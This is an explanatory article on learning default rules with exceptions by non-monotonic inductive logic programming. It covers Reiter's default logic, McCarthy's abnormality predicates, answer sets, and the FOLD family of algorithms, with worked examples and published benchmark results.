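# Learning default rules with exceptions by non-monotonic inductive logic programming

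## What is a default rule with exceptions?

A default rule is a general rule that holds unless an exception applies. For example, birds fly unless they are penguins, and vehicles stop at a red light unless they are exempt. Such rules are common in everyday knowledge. Simon Fraser University's lecture slides *Nonmonotonic Reasoning and ASP* go further and claim that common-sense subjects have almost no interesting rules without exceptions.

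Inductive logic programming is the branch of machine learning in which programs learn logical rules from examples. Some of these programs can learn default rules with exceptions, and they differ from other learners mainly in how they treat counterexamples. A learner that tolerates noise (wrong labels or descriptions) may treat a flightless bird as an error in the data. A learner of default rules looks for a feature that the flightless birds share and, if it finds one, adds an "unless" condition to the rule.

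### Learning rules from examples

Most machine learning represents its data as tables. Inductive logic programming uses atoms, short statements that apply a predicate (a property or relation) to particular things, as in `enjoys_lego(alice)`. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, introduce the field with four people, of whom only Alice is happy. The learner starts with background knowledge: Alice and Bob are lego builders, Claire and Dave are estate agents, and Alice and Claire enjoy lego. It also receives one positive example, `happy(alice)`, and three negative ones, `happy(bob)`, `happy(claire)` and `happy(dave)`. Its task is to find a hypothesis, a set of rules that accounts for the examples:

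```
happy(X) :- lego_builder(X), enjoys_lego(X).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", the comma means "and", and X stands for anything. The part of the rule before `:-` is its head, and the part after is its body. Under this rule, anyone who builds lego and enjoys it is happy.

The hypothesis space is the set of all hypotheses that the learner may consider. Left unrestricted it is infinite, so the user narrows it, for instance by limiting the predicates or the number of variables in a rule. In the lego example the shorter rule `happy(X) :- lego_builder(X)` fails because it also makes Bob happy, and `happy(X) :- estate_agent(X)` fails because it leaves Alice out. Writing B for the background knowledge, H for the hypothesis and ⊨ for "entails", the full requirement is:

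- H is complete: B ∪ H ⊨ e for every positive example e.
- H is consistent: B ∪ H ⊭ e for every negative example e.

Real data often contain errors, so there may be no sensible hypothesis that meets both conditions. Most systems therefore look for rules that cover (that is, entail) many positive examples and few negative ones. Aleph, a widely used system, by default scores each rule by the number of positive examples it covers minus the number of negative examples it covers.

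### Conclusions that new facts can overturn

The lego rule is a Horn rule, here meaning that every condition in its body is positive. A program made of Horn rules is monotonic, meaning that new facts can add conclusions but never remove them. Classical logic is also monotonic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) defines this property as follows: whatever follows from a set of premises also follows from any larger set that contains them. Ordinary reasoning about birds is not monotonic. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety flies, but withdraws the conclusion on hearing that Tweety is a penguin.

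Raymond Reiter's *On Reasoning by Default* (1978) explains why classical logic has no good way to express "birds fly". The obvious version ("all birds fly, penguins are birds, penguins do not fly") is contradictory as soon as there is a penguin. Building the exceptions into the rule, so that every bird that is not a penguin, not an ostrich and so on flies, avoids the contradiction. But if we know only that Tweety is a bird, we can't conclude that Tweety flies, because we would first have to prove that Tweety is not a penguin, an ostrich or any other exception. Reiter's solution was an operator meaning "fail to deduce". If X is a bird, and we fail to deduce that X is a penguin or an ostrich, we may conclude that X flies.

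Logic programs have an operator of this kind called negation as failure, under which `not p` counts as true when nothing proves p. Cropper and Dumančić illustrate it with a two-line program.

```
sunny.
happy :- sunny, not weekday.
```

`happy` follows because nothing here proves `weekday`. If we add the fact `weekday`, `happy` no longer follows. A logic is non-monotonic if adding a fact can remove a conclusion in this way, and non-monotonic inductive logic programming learns rules in such a logic.

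Negation as failure relies on the closed-world assumption, which treats anything unprovable as false. Reiter used an airline timetable to show when this is reasonable. A traveller who finds no direct Air Canada flight from Vancouver to New York in the timetable can rightly conclude that there is none, because timetables aim to list every flight. The same inference produces errors when records are incomplete. If nobody recorded that a siren was on, a learner that uses negation as failure will treat it as off.

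Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, developed the idea into a logic in which default conclusions are beliefs that later observations may overturn. A default in this logic has a prerequisite, a justification and a conclusion. For example, if X is a bird (the prerequisite) and assuming that X flies is consistent with everything else one believes (the justification), then one concludes that X flies.

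Default rules can conflict. In a standard example, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quakers are usually pacifists, Republicans usually are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Applying either default first blocks the other. Default logic allows both results, as alternative sets of beliefs called extensions.

### Abnormality predicates

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed a tidier way to write exceptions down. McCarthy (1985), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, gathered them under a single predicate, *ab*, short for "abnormal". In the notation of logic programs his treatment of birds becomes:

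```
fly(X) :- bird(X), not ab(X).
ab(X)  :- penguin(X).
```

The default is now on one line and its exceptions are on others. If ostriches turn out not to fly either, we can add `ab(X) :- ostrich(X)` without changing the default.

McCarthy observed that every object is abnormal in some way, so he tied each use of *ab* to one aspect of an object. A penguin, for example, is abnormal in that it cannot fly, but it still has feathers like any other bird. Learning programs get the same effect by creating a separate numbered predicate (`ab0`, `ab1` and so on) for each default that needs one.

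The abnormality rule `ab(X) :- penguin(X)` only removes the reason for concluding that penguins can fly, without stating that they cannot. McCarthy wrote a separate default for "penguins normally do not fly", with its own abnormality condition. In a logic program with negation as failure, removing the reason is usually enough, because the program treats "the penguin flies" as false if no other rule proves it.

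Circumscription, McCarthy's method for drawing conclusions from such rules, assumes that as few things are abnormal as the known facts permit. It does not require that most birds fly. McCarthy listed seven uses of non-monotonic reasoning, and several have nothing to do with frequency. One is as a convention of communication. For example, a customer who orders a bird cage need not mention that the bird can fly, and can refuse to pay for a cage without a top, but a customer with a penguin has to say so. Another is to represent a policy, such as holding a meeting on Wednesday unless someone decides otherwise.

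The Simon Fraser University slides similarly distinguish statistical defaults, such as "most students know CPR", from conventional ones, such as "stop for a red light". Such a convention is a norm, a rule about what agents ought to do or may do, so drivers can break it often without making it false.

### Answer sets and stratified programs

Once rules contain `not`, a program's conclusions are no longer obvious, because one rule may depend on the failure to prove something that another rule proves. Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz addressed this problem in 1988 by defining a stable model, now more often called an answer set. To find one, we guess a complete set of conclusions and check that the program reproduces it. For example, suppose we add the rule `bird(X) :- penguin(X)` and the facts `bird(tweety)` and `penguin(polly)` to the two rules above. We guess that Tweety is a bird and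 flies, and that Polly is a penguin, a bird and abnormal. The check has four steps.

1. Write out every rule once for Tweety and once for Polly.
2. Delete each rule that contains `not a` for some atom a in the guess. The guess includes `ab(polly)`, so the rule that would make Polly fly disappears.
3. Strike out the remaining `not` conditions. Tweety's rule becomes `fly(tweety) :- bird(tweety)`.
4. Draw every conclusion that the remaining rules support.

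The result matches the guess exactly, so the guess is an answer set. No guess in which Polly flies is an answer set. If such a guess includes `ab(polly)`, the rules give no way to derive that Polly flies. If it omits `ab(polly)`, that atom still follows from the rules, so the result differs from the guess.

Some programs have several answer sets. The Simon Fraser University slides give the pair "birds fly unless there is proof that they do not" and "penguins do not fly unless there is proof that they do". For a penguin named Opus, this pair has one answer set in which he flies and another in which he does not. The slides fix this by adding an abnormality predicate that exempts penguins from the first default. Other programs have no answer set, such as the single rule `p :- not p`. If p is absent from the guess, the rule proves it, and if p is present, step 2 deletes the only rule that could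 prove it.

Stratified programs avoid both difficulties. A program is stratified if we can assign each predicate a level so that the head of every rule is at least as high as the rule's positive conditions and strictly higher than its negated ones. In the bird program, `bird`, `penguin` and `ab` can be at level 0 and `fly` at level 1. We evaluate the program from the lowest level up, so everything about `ab` is settled before we evaluate `not ab(X)`. A stratified program therefore has exactly one answer set. The two defaults about Opus cannot be given such levels, because each depends on the other's conclusion not being provable.

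FOLD, which Shakerin, Salazar and Gupta introduced in *A New Algorithm to Automate Inductive Learning of Default Theories* (2017), produces only stratified programs, while ILASP can also learn programs with several answer sets.

### Why ordinary learners miss defaults

A learner restricted to Horn rules cannot express "unless". Shakerin and colleagues use a small example in which Tweety and Et are birds that fly, while Polly, a penguin, and Kitty, a cat, do not. If a Horn rule derives that Tweety flies from the fact that Tweety is a bird, it also derives that Polly flies, because Polly is a bird too. Adding the fact that Polly is a penguin cannot undo that conclusion. The learner can either accept the error about Polly or list the fliers by name instead of learning a general rule. Shakerin and colleagues report both behaviors in existing systems, and object that such systems treat exceptions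 and noise alike.

A user could rescue the Horn learner with a ready-made predicate such as `ordinary_bird`. But then the user has already found the exceptions.

FOIL, which Ross Quinlan published in 1990, can use negated conditions, so "unless" is within its reach. It begins with a rule that has no conditions and hence covers everything. It then adds one condition at a time, always the one with the highest information gain, until the rule covers no negative examples. After that it sets aside the positive examples it has covered and starts another rule for the rest. The gain from adding a condition is

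gain = t × [ log₂( p₁ / (p₁ + n₁) ) − log₂( p₀ / (p₀ + n₀) ) ]

where p₀ and n₀ count the positive and negative examples that the rule covers before the addition, p₁ and n₁ count them afterwards, and t is the number of positive examples covered both before and after. A condition thus gains by raising the share of positive examples among those covered, and gains more if it keeps many of them.

In the bird example, according to Shakerin and colleagues, FOIL would learn

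```
fly(X) :- not cat(X), not penguin(X).
```

This rule classifies all four animals correctly, but it is a poor account of flight because it doesn't mention birds. It implies that a dog or a stone flies, since neither can be proved to be a cat or a penguin. The intended rule was `fly(X) :- bird(X), not penguin(X)`.

Shakerin and colleagues report no run of FOIL on this example, and the formula supports a weaker claim than theirs. At the outset two of the four animals fly. Three conditions have a positive gain:

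| First condition | Fliers covered | Non-fliers covered | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bird(X)` | 2 | 1 (Polly) | 0.83 |
| `not cat(X)` | 2 | 1 (Polly) | 0.83 |
| `not penguin(X)` | 2 | 1 (Kitty) | 0.83 |

`bird(X)` and `not cat(X)` tie because FOIL's measure gives them the same credit when they exclude the same number of animals. Whichever one FOIL happens to pick, its next step adds `not penguin(X)`, which produces either the intended rule or the rule about cats and penguins. So FOIL can find the default here, but its measure does not favor it.

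### The red-light data

An invented data set lets us compare methods on the same numbers. Sixty road users reach a red traffic light for vehicles, and an observer records what each one is and whether they stop. The background knowledge uses the predicates `vehicle`, `pedestrian` and `siren`, where `siren` means a siren that is switched on. The predicate to learn is `stops`.

| Road users | Number | Recorded facts | Stops? |
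|---|---|---|---|
| v1 to v39 | 39 | vehicle | yes |
| v40 | 1 | vehicle | no |
| v41 to v48 | 8 | vehicle, siren | no |
| p1 to p12 | 12 | pedestrian | no |

That makes 39 positive examples and 21 negative ones. A person who looked at the table would say that vehicles stop unless the siren is on, and that v40 broke the rule. As a logic program, the general part of that answer is:

```
stops(X) :- vehicle(X), not ab(X).
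ab(X)    :- siren(X).
```

The 21 road users who do not stop all have the same label, but their reasons differ. The light does not apply to the pedestrians, so they are outside the rule rather than exceptions to it. The eight vehicles with sirens form a systematic exception, which is a class of counterexamples that share a feature the learner can describe. The remaining case, v40, is an isolated violation, which is a counterexample that shares no such feature with others. The driver really did run the light, so v40 is not a recording error, but a learner may well treat it as noise.

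A Horn learner does badly on these data. Its best rule is `stops(X) :- vehicle(X)`, which covers all 39 positive examples and nine negative ones, for a value of 30 on Aleph's default measure. Adding the positive condition `siren(X)` would only restrict the rule to vehicles that did not stop. The nine errors are the eight vehicles with sirens and v40, and the rule does not distinguish v40 from the other eight. Adding an exception for sirens reduces the errors to one and raises the value to 38.

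As in the bird example, FOIL's first step produces a tie. `vehicle(X)` and `not pedestrian(X)` cover the same 48 road users, so each has a gain of about 12.6, compared with 8.1 for `not siren(X)`. Whichever condition FOIL picks, it adds `not siren(X)` in the second step. It may therefore learn either "vehicles without a siren stop" or "anything that is neither a pedestrian nor sounding a siren stops". Both rules fit the 60 cases equally well, but the second also predicts that a stray dog stops at the light.

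Neither version gets v40 right. The recorded facts about v40 are the same as those about v1 to v39, so any rule that uses only these three predicates must treat all 40 cars alike. Unless the learner may mention v40 by name, its rule will get either v40 or the 39 cars that stopped wrong. The program that a person would want accepts the one error and concludes `stops(v40)`, although v40 did not stop. The program doesn't state that v40 broke the rule, but a person who reads the rule as a norm can infer this from the mismatch between that conclusion and the label.

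## How does FOLD learn a rule and then its exceptions?

FOLD (First Order Learner of Default) finds a general rule first and then looks for its exceptions. It extends FOIL and, like FOIL, builds a rule by repeatedly adding the condition with the highest information gain. The main difference is that FOLD allows only positive conditions in the general part of a rule. It cannot add `not cat(X)` or `not pedestrian(X)` there, and this avoids the ties that could lead FOIL to a poor rule about birds or red lights.

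Once no positive condition improves the rule, any negative examples it still covers must be exceptions or noise. Shakerin and colleagues separate the two by looking for a feature these examples share. FOLD searches for that feature by treating the examples as a new concept to learn.

### The algorithm

The procedure has six steps.

1. Start with a rule that has no conditions and therefore covers every example.
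2. Compute the gain of each positive condition. If the best gain is above zero, add that condition, set aside the examples that the rule no longer covers, and repeat.
3. If the rule covers no negative examples, it is finished.
4. If it still covers some, but no condition has a gain above zero, swap the examples. The covered negatives become positives and the covered positives become negatives. If some condition now has a gain above zero, run the whole algorithm on the swapped examples. The rules that it returns describe the exceptions. Give them a new head, such as `ab0(X)`, and add `not ab0(X)` to the original rule.
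5. If no condition has a gain above zero after the swap, replace the rule with a list of its positive examples by name.
6. Remove the positive examples that the finished rule covers, and go back to step 1 until none are left.

FOLD also lists the remaining positive examples by name if no condition has a gain above zero at the start of a rule. The `enumerate` function in the pseudocode writes these lists.

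The published description is inconsistent about which examples the recursive call uses. In the bird example of Shakerin and colleagues, FOLD drops Tweety and Et as soon as `bird(X)` covers them, so the recursive call has Polly as its only positive example and no negative ones. But without negative examples, every condition has a gain of zero, so FOLD could not find the penguin exception that the paper reports. The worked example in *FOLD-R++* (2021), Huaduo Wang and Gopal Gupta's paper on a later version of the algorithm, keeps the covered positive examples as counterexamples, as step 4 does.

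A second slip in the printed pseudocode is that it discards the negative examples the rule still covers, such as Polly, when it should keep only those. *Induction of Non-monotonic Logic Programs To Explain Statistical Learning Models* (Shakerin, 2019) gives a corrected line.

### FOLD on the red-light data

At the start, 39 of the 60 road users are positive examples. Adding `vehicle(X)` leaves 48 road users, including all 39 that stopped, so its gain is

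39 × [ log₂(39/48) − log₂(39/60) ] ≈ 12.6

The conditions `pedestrian(X)` and `siren(X)` cover nobody who stopped, so their gain is zero. FOLD adds `vehicle(X)`. The rule still covers nine negatives (v40 and the eight vehicles with sirens), and no further positive condition helps, so FOLD swaps the examples. The nine vehicles that did not stop are now the positives, and the 39 that did are the negatives. `siren(X)` covers eight of the nine and none of the 39, for a gain of

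8 × [ log₂(8/8) − log₂(9/48) ] ≈ 19.3

This rule is finished because it covers no vehicle that stopped. Only v40 is left, and it has the same recorded facts as the 39 cars. No condition has any gain, so FOLD lists v40 by name.

| Stage | Positives | Negatives | Best condition | Gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default, first condition | 39 | 21 | `vehicle(X)` | 12.6 | 9 negatives still covered |
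| Default, second condition | 39 | 9 | none | 0 | swap the examples |
| Exceptions, first rule | 9 | 39 | `siren(X)` | 19.3 | covers 8 of the 9 |
| Exceptions, second rule | 1 (v40) | 39 | none | 0 | list v40 by name |

The learned program is:

```
stops(X) :- vehicle(X), not ab0(X).
ab0(X)   :- siren(X).
ab0(X)   :- member(X, [v40]).
```

The condition `member(X, [v40])` is true only if X appears in the list. The program classifies all 60 road users correctly, and it predicts that a new car without a siren will stop. A person would write the same program, except for its last line.

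That last line matters if we want to read the rule as a norm, because it puts v40 under the same predicate as the ambulances. Without it, v40's label would contradict the program and reveal the violation. *Heuristic Based Induction of Answer Set Programs* (Shakerin and Gupta, 2018) describes outliers as examples that neither the default nor the exceptions cover. On the red-light data, however, FOLD reaches v40 while learning exceptions, so v40 becomes one of them. A reader can still tell the two kinds of case apart, because the program covers the ambulances with a general condition but lists v40 by name.

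### The same data without sirens

Suppose the eight vehicles with sirens had never come to the light. Of the remaining 52 road users, 39 stopped. `vehicle(X)` now has a gain of about 14.8, and v40 is the only negative example it still covers. One might expect FOLD to learn the same default with v40 as its only exception.

The printed pseudocode has a different result. Before FOLD calls itself to learn exceptions, it checks whether any condition has a gain on the swapped examples (step 4). The only positive example after the swap is v40, which has the same description as the 39 negatives, so every gain is zero and the check fails. FOLD then goes to step 5 and replaces the default with a list of everyone who stopped:

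```
stops(X) :- member(X, [v1, v2, ..., v39]).
```

The dots stand for the other 36 names. This program fits all 52 examples but contains no general rule about traffic lights, so it does not predict that a fortieth law-abiding car will stop.

So one driver who runs a light can make FOLD lose the default if the examples include no ambulances, because FOLD then never calls itself recursively. If there are ambulances, `siren(X)` passes the check, FOLD makes the recursive call, and v40 ends up in a short list inside the exceptions.

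The pseudocode in Shakerin and Gupta and in Shakerin has the same check, so it leads to the same collapse. The working program may behave differently. Shakerin also describes a maximum rule length and a principle that limits the length of the learned program to identify noise, but the pseudocode includes only the maximum rule length.

### Why FOLD memorises noise

Shakerin and colleagues prove three theorems about FOLD:

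- It terminates on any finite set of examples.
- The program it learns covers no negative example.
- The program it learns covers every positive example.

FOLD terminates because each finished rule removes at least one positive example and the sets of examples shrink along any chain of recursive calls. The other two theorems follow from its stopping conditions. FOLD finishes a rule only when the rule covers no negative examples, and it finishes the program only when every positive example is covered.

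FOLD cannot accept a single error under these guarantees, and on the red-light data any program without errors has to name a specific individual. If v40 had stopped and the observer had written down the wrong label, FOLD would memorise the mistake, because the theorems hold only if it reproduces the labels as given.

A shorter list would also satisfy the three theorems. In the data without sirens, the default `vehicle(X)` with v40 as a named exception would be enough. FOLD lists 39 names because of the order of its steps.

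Nor do the theorems say anything about new examples. A program that merely lists the positives satisfies them.

### Exceptions to exceptions

The recursive call is a complete run of FOLD, so it can find exceptions to the exceptions. Shakerin and colleagues illustrate this with super-penguins, an imaginary kind of penguin that can fly. In their data, six things fly (two ordinary birds, two super-penguins and two undamaged planes) and five do not (two ordinary penguins, two damaged planes and a cat). They report that FOLD learns three rules: planes fly unless they are damaged, birds fly unless they are penguins, and super-penguins fly.

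These rules classify everything correctly, but they contain no exception to an exception, because super-penguins have a separate rule. FOLD learns that rule first because it has the higher initial gain. `superpenguin(X)` covers two fliers and nothing else, for a gain of 1.75, while `bird(X)` covers four fliers and two penguins, for a gain of 1.16. FOLD then removes the super-penguins from the examples. When it learns the rule about birds, no flying penguins are left, so the exception for penguins needs no exception of its own.

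A nested version of the rules would be:

```
fly(X) :- bird(X), not ab0(X).
ab0(X) :- penguin(X), not ab1(X).
ab1(X) :- superpenguin(X).
```

FOLD does learn nested rules from other data. One data set describes mushrooms that are either poisonous or edible, and part of the program that FOLD learns from it is:

```
poisonous(X) :- gill_size_narrow(X), not ab2(X).
ab2(X)       :- gill_spacing_crowded(X), not ab1(X).
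ab1(X)       :- stalk_shape_enlarging(X).
```

Under these rules, mushrooms with narrow gills are poisonous unless the gills are crowded, but this exception does not apply if the stalk widens. Each `not` reverses the conclusion of the level above it.

### Numbers and greedy choices

FOLD handles only categories, such as `siren` or `bird`. Shakerin and colleagues also introduced FOLD-R, which can use numbers. For each numeric feature it sorts the values, tries a threshold between each pair of neighbours, and keeps the one with the highest gain. They tested it on a well-known example with 14 days of weather, on nine of which people played tennis:

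```
play(X) :- overcast(X).
play(X) :- temperature(X,A), A ≤ 75, not ab0(X).
ab0(X)  :- windy(X), rainy(X).
ab0(X)  :- humidity(X,A), A ≥ 95, sunny(X).
```

These rules fit all 14 days, but the last exception is based on a single case, because only one day in the table is both sunny and at least 95% humid. FOLD-R lists a case by name only when it cannot describe what sets the case apart. When it can, one example is enough to create a general exception.

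All these algorithms are greedy: at each step they add the condition with the highest gain and never reconsider it. That condition may lead to a worse rule than one with a lower gain would have. *A Clustering and Demotion Based Algorithm for Inductive Learning of Default Theories* (Wang, Shakerin and Gupta, 2021) explains how this leads to extra rules. Positive examples often form several clusters, and a greedy choice may split one, so that FOLD needs a separate rule for each half. The paper's algorithm groups similar positive examples before it learns any rules. FOLD removes examples once a rule covers them, but this algorithm only reduces their weight, so they still influence later choices.

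Shakerin tried another remedy, LIME-FOLD, which uses a more accurate but opaque classifier to guide the rule learner. LIME, a tool for explaining such classifiers, estimates which features mattered most to each prediction, and the rule learner uses only those features. One test used Adult, a set of 32,561 census records, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. LIME-FOLD needed six rules, compared with nearly 130 for Aleph.

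### FOLD-R++

FOLD-R++ changes how the algorithm chooses conditions, when it starts looking for exceptions, and what it does with cases that have no pattern. *FOLD-RM* (Wang, Shakerin and Gupta, 2022) gives the full pseudocode for FOLD-R++.

Much of FOLD-R++'s speed comes from keeping running totals. To choose a threshold for a car's speed, for example, a learner has to compare "at most 30", "at most 31" and so on. FOLD-R++ counts the positive and negative examples at each value once, then adds up the counts in order, which gives the totals for every threshold without another pass through the data. With M examples and N features, finding the best condition takes time proportional to M × N. A whole run takes time proportional to N × M³ in the worst case, which would require every rule to cover only one example and every condition to exclude only one.

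FOLD-R++ needs no special preparation for mixed data. If a feature contains both numbers and text, FOLD-R++ treats any numeric comparison with text as false, and it treats a missing value as text. Many other learners must first turn each category into a separate yes-or-no column, which can make a table very large.

The measure of gain is also new. Let tp and fp be the numbers of positive and negative examples that a condition covers, fn and tn the numbers of positive and negative examples that it excludes, and N the total number of examples. Then

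gain = (1/N) × [ F(tp, fp) + F(fp, tp) + F(tn, fn) + F(fn, tn) ], where F(a, b) = a × log₂( a / (a + b) )

and F is zero if a is zero. FOIL's measure looks only at the examples that a condition covers, while this one also considers whether the excluded examples belong together. A perfect split has a gain of zero and any other split has a negative gain. FOLD-R++ rules out conditions that are wrong more often than right.

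Zero is now the best possible gain, so a gain of zero can no longer trigger the search for exceptions. FOLD-R++ instead uses a parameter called `ratio`, normally set to 0.5. At that setting, it starts looking for exceptions once the rule covers at most half as many negatives as positives.

On the red-light data, `vehicle(X)` has a gain of −0.56, the best available. The rule covers 39 positives and nine negatives, and nine is less than half of 39, so FOLD-R++ swaps the examples straight away. `siren(X)` then has a gain of −0.14 and covers eight of the nine. For v40, FOLD-R++ tries to learn one more rule, finds that the rule would not cover v40, and stops. It has no `enumerate` function. The result is:

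```
stops(X) :- vehicle(X), not ab1(X).
ab1(X)   :- siren(X).
```

This is the program a person would want, with v40 left as an error. If we remove the eight vehicles with sirens, FOLD-R++ still learns the default, `stops(X) :- vehicle(X)`, again with one error. However, FOLD's guarantees no longer hold, so FOLD-R++ may leave positive examples uncovered and cover some negative ones.

FOLD-R++ also allows negated conditions in the general part of a rule, which FOLD bans. This brings back FOIL's problem, because `not pedestrian(X)` again ties with `vehicle(X)`. FOLD-R++ could even learn the wrong rule if the traffic were different. `vehicle(X)` excludes 12 pedestrians, and `not siren(X)` excludes eight vehicles. If 13 vehicles with sirens had come to the light instead of eight, `not siren(X)` would have the higher gain, and FOLD-R++ would learn that everything without a siren stops, including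 stray dogs, with pedestrians as the exception.

### FOLD-RM and FOLD-SE

FOLD-RM extends FOLD-R++ to more than two classes. It finds the most common label among the remaining examples, learns one rule for that label, removes the examples that the rule classifies correctly, and repeats. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a cat, a dog and a bear live on land, and a whale and a clownfish live in water. "Land" is the most common label, so FOLD-RM first learns that mammals live on land unless they are whales. It then learns two rules for water, one for fish and one for whales. Each rule applies only if all the earlier ones fail.

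*FOLD-SE* (Wang and Gupta, 2022) introduces an algorithm of the same name, designed to keep programs short however large the data set is. On large data sets, FOLD-R++ learns many rules that hardly ever apply. For example, one of its programs for the Adult data set has nine rules. On the test data, two of them cover 3,428 and 1,999 people, and the other seven cover three people in total.

FOLD-SE makes two main changes. The first is a new measure for choosing conditions, which the paper calls Magic Gini Impurity. The printed formula is

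tp × fp / (tp + fp)² + tn × fn / (tn + fn)²

but it does not match the paper's own worked example. With tp = 3, fn = 4, tn = 8 and fp = 0 it gives 0.22, while the paper reports −0.38. All the scores in that example fit a different formula:

score = − [ √(tp × fp) + √(tn × fn) ] / N

This score is zero when a condition separates the two labels perfectly, and it falls as the labels mix. Using the new measure in FOLD-R++ cut the average number of rules from 17.5 to 8.3, while average accuracy stayed at 88%. The measure made almost no difference to ordinary decision trees, and Wang and Gupta do not know why.

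FOLD-SE's other change is a parameter called `tail`, the minimum number of training examples a rule must cover. FOLD-SE discards any rule that covers fewer, including rules for exceptions. The default is 0.5% of the training examples. For 60 road users that is less than one, so FOLD-SE keeps the siren rule. If the same eight vehicles with sirens were among 2,000 road users, the minimum would be ten, and FOLD-SE would drop the exception even though all eight share a clear feature.

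On the Adult dataset, FOLD-SE replaces the nine rules with two, which predict when a person earns at most $50,000. The first applies to people who are not married and have capital gains of at most $6,849. The second applies to married people with capital gains of at most $5,013 and an education level of at most 12. The accuracy is 85%, the same as with nine rules. The new program has no exceptions, so it is no longer a default with an "unless" clause.

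XFOLD, Shakerin and Gupta's extension of the FOLD family, can learn programs with several answer sets, such as one that colours a map so that neighbouring regions have different colours.

### Accuracy, rule counts and times

Most tests of the FOLD family use public data sets from the UCI repository and tenfold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten equal parts. The learner predicts each part after training on the other nine.

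In 2017, Shakerin and colleagues compared FOLD-R with Aleph on ten data sets. FOLD-R was more accurate on six, equal on three and slightly worse on one.

| Data set | Examples | Aleph | FOLD-R | FOLD-R time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| credit-j | 125 | 53% | 81% | 20 s |
| credit-g | 1,000 | 70.9% | 78% | 87 s |
| Iris | 150 | 85.9% | 95% | 1.3 s |
| Labor | 57 | 89% | 94% | 0.4 s |
| Ecoli | 336 | 91% | 90% | 6.1 s |
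| Mushroom | 7,724 | 100% | 100% | 11.4 s |

Shakerin and colleagues credit the abnormality predicates for the large lead over Aleph on credit-j, where FOLD-R learned four rules that use them. On Ecoli, where it learned no such rules, the two systems were within a point of each other, which supports this explanation. But the researchers chose some of the data sets because Aleph was known to do badly on them, so FOLD-R's usual advantage is probably smaller than the table shows.

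They also report that FOLD needs four rules for Mushroom, where Aleph and FOIL need nine. This count leaves out five rules that define exceptions, so FOLD's full program also has nine rules, but with 12 conditions in total, compared with 18 for Aleph and FOIL.

FOLD-R++ made a much bigger difference to the number of rules. On the Adult data set, *FOLD-R++* reports an average of 595.5 rules for FOLD-R and 16.7 for FOLD-R++. Wang and Gupta later compared FOLD-R++ and FOLD-SE with RIPPER, a widely used rule learner from 1995, on 19 data sets. Each cell below gives the accuracy and the average number of rules.

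| Data set | Examples | RIPPER | FOLD-R++ | FOLD-SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 270 | 76%, 5.4 rules | 77%, 15.9 rules | 74%, 4.0 rules |
| EEG | 14,980 | 55%, 43.4 rules | 72%, 69.1 rules | 67%, 5.1 rules |
| Adult | 32,561 | 71%, 41.4 rules | 84%, 16.8 rules | 84%, 2.0 rules |
| Rain in Australia | 145,460 | 63%, 180.1 rules | 79%, 48.2 rules | 82%, 2.5 rules |
| Average of all 19 | 13,873 | 81%, 23.6 rules | 88%, 18.1 rules | 88%, 4.2 rules |

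On Rain in Australia, RIPPER took 52 minutes, FOLD-R++ 26 seconds and FOLD-SE 10 seconds. Shorter programs are usually almost as accurate, but on EEG, FOLD-SE was five points less accurate than FOLD-R++. An ordinary decision tree with over 1,100 nodes reached 85% on the same data.

High accuracy can also be less impressive when most records belong to one class. In the Parkinson's data, 564 of the 756 records are in the larger class, so a program that always predicted that class would be right 75% of the time, compared with 82% for FOLD-SE.

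The comparisons with XGBoost, a popular classifier that combines many small decision trees, need more caution. Wang and colleagues reported 91% for FOLD-RM and only 29% for XGBoost on Dry Bean, a task of telling seven kinds of bean apart. On a data set about weightlifting, they reported 100% and 51%. But in the later FOLD-SE paper, XGBoost scored 93% and 100% on the same two data sets, so FOLD-RM's large leads were probably due to a poor XGBoost set-up. FOLD-RM also scored far below XGBoost on some data sets, with 33% against 100% on Avila, which has 12 classes, and 8% against 45% on Yeast.

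On two-class problems, Wang and Gupta found that FOLD-SE and XGBoost both averaged 88% accuracy. FOLD-SE took 1.4 seconds on average and XGBoost took 78 seconds. On a data set of 30,000 credit card customers, FOLD-SE used 53 MB of memory, while XGBoost could not run on a computer with 16 GB because splitting the categories into separate columns would have needed about 39 GB.

These figures come from the developers of the algorithms. *Interpretable Hybrid Machine Learning Models Using FOLD-R++ and Answer Set Programming* (Wielinga and Heyninck, 2025) reports an independent test of FOLD-R++ on five medical and biological data sets, with ten random splits of each. FOLD-R++ scored 74.3% on heart disease, 93.4% on autism screening, 94.4% on breast cancer and 95.2% on Ecoli, which is close to the developers' own results. A random forest, another method that combines decision trees, scored about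 one to five points higher on each.

The fifth data set, on kidney disease, is the outlier. FOLD-R++ scored 62.0% on it, compared with 99% in the developers' tests. Its F1 score, which combines the share of predicted cases that are real with the share of real cases it finds, was 76%. If 62% of the patients were ill, a program that called every patient ill would get nearly the same two scores. The low scores may therefore come from how the data were prepared for this test.

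Wielinga and Heyninck also noticed that the learned rules varied from one split of the data to the next. They were mainly interested in using the rules as a backup when another classifier was less than 60% confident. On autism screening, this raised one weak classifier's accuracy from 72.6% to 94.0% but lowered the random forest's from 97.4% to 96.1%.

Murthy, Sebastian and colleagues (2025), a team that includes FOLD's developers, ran FOLD-SE and FOLD-R++ once on each data set for *Comparative Analysis of FOLD-SE vs. FOLD-R++ in Binary Classification*. On a set of loan applications, FOLD-R++ learned 13 general rules and 29 exception rules, while FOLD-SE learned two general rules and no exceptions. Both were right about 81% of the time, which suggests that most of the exceptions contributed little. Results varied widely between data sets, with FOLD-SE nine points worse on autism screening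 and 17 points better on Sonar. FOLD-SE was also slower on most data sets, contrary to the earlier tests, but it ran through a website while FOLD-R++ ran on a laptop.

Murthy and colleagues also report nearly perfect scores for FOLD-SE on problems with several classes, including 100% on Glass and 99% on Dry Bean. These are hard to reconcile with earlier results of 63% for FOLD-RM on Glass and 90% for FOLD-SE on Dry Bean. One possible cause is that the team added a column of ID numbers to each file. If a file lists its examples class by class and the learner can use the ID as a feature, it can predict the class from the ID.

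## How does ILASP learn a rule and its exceptions together?

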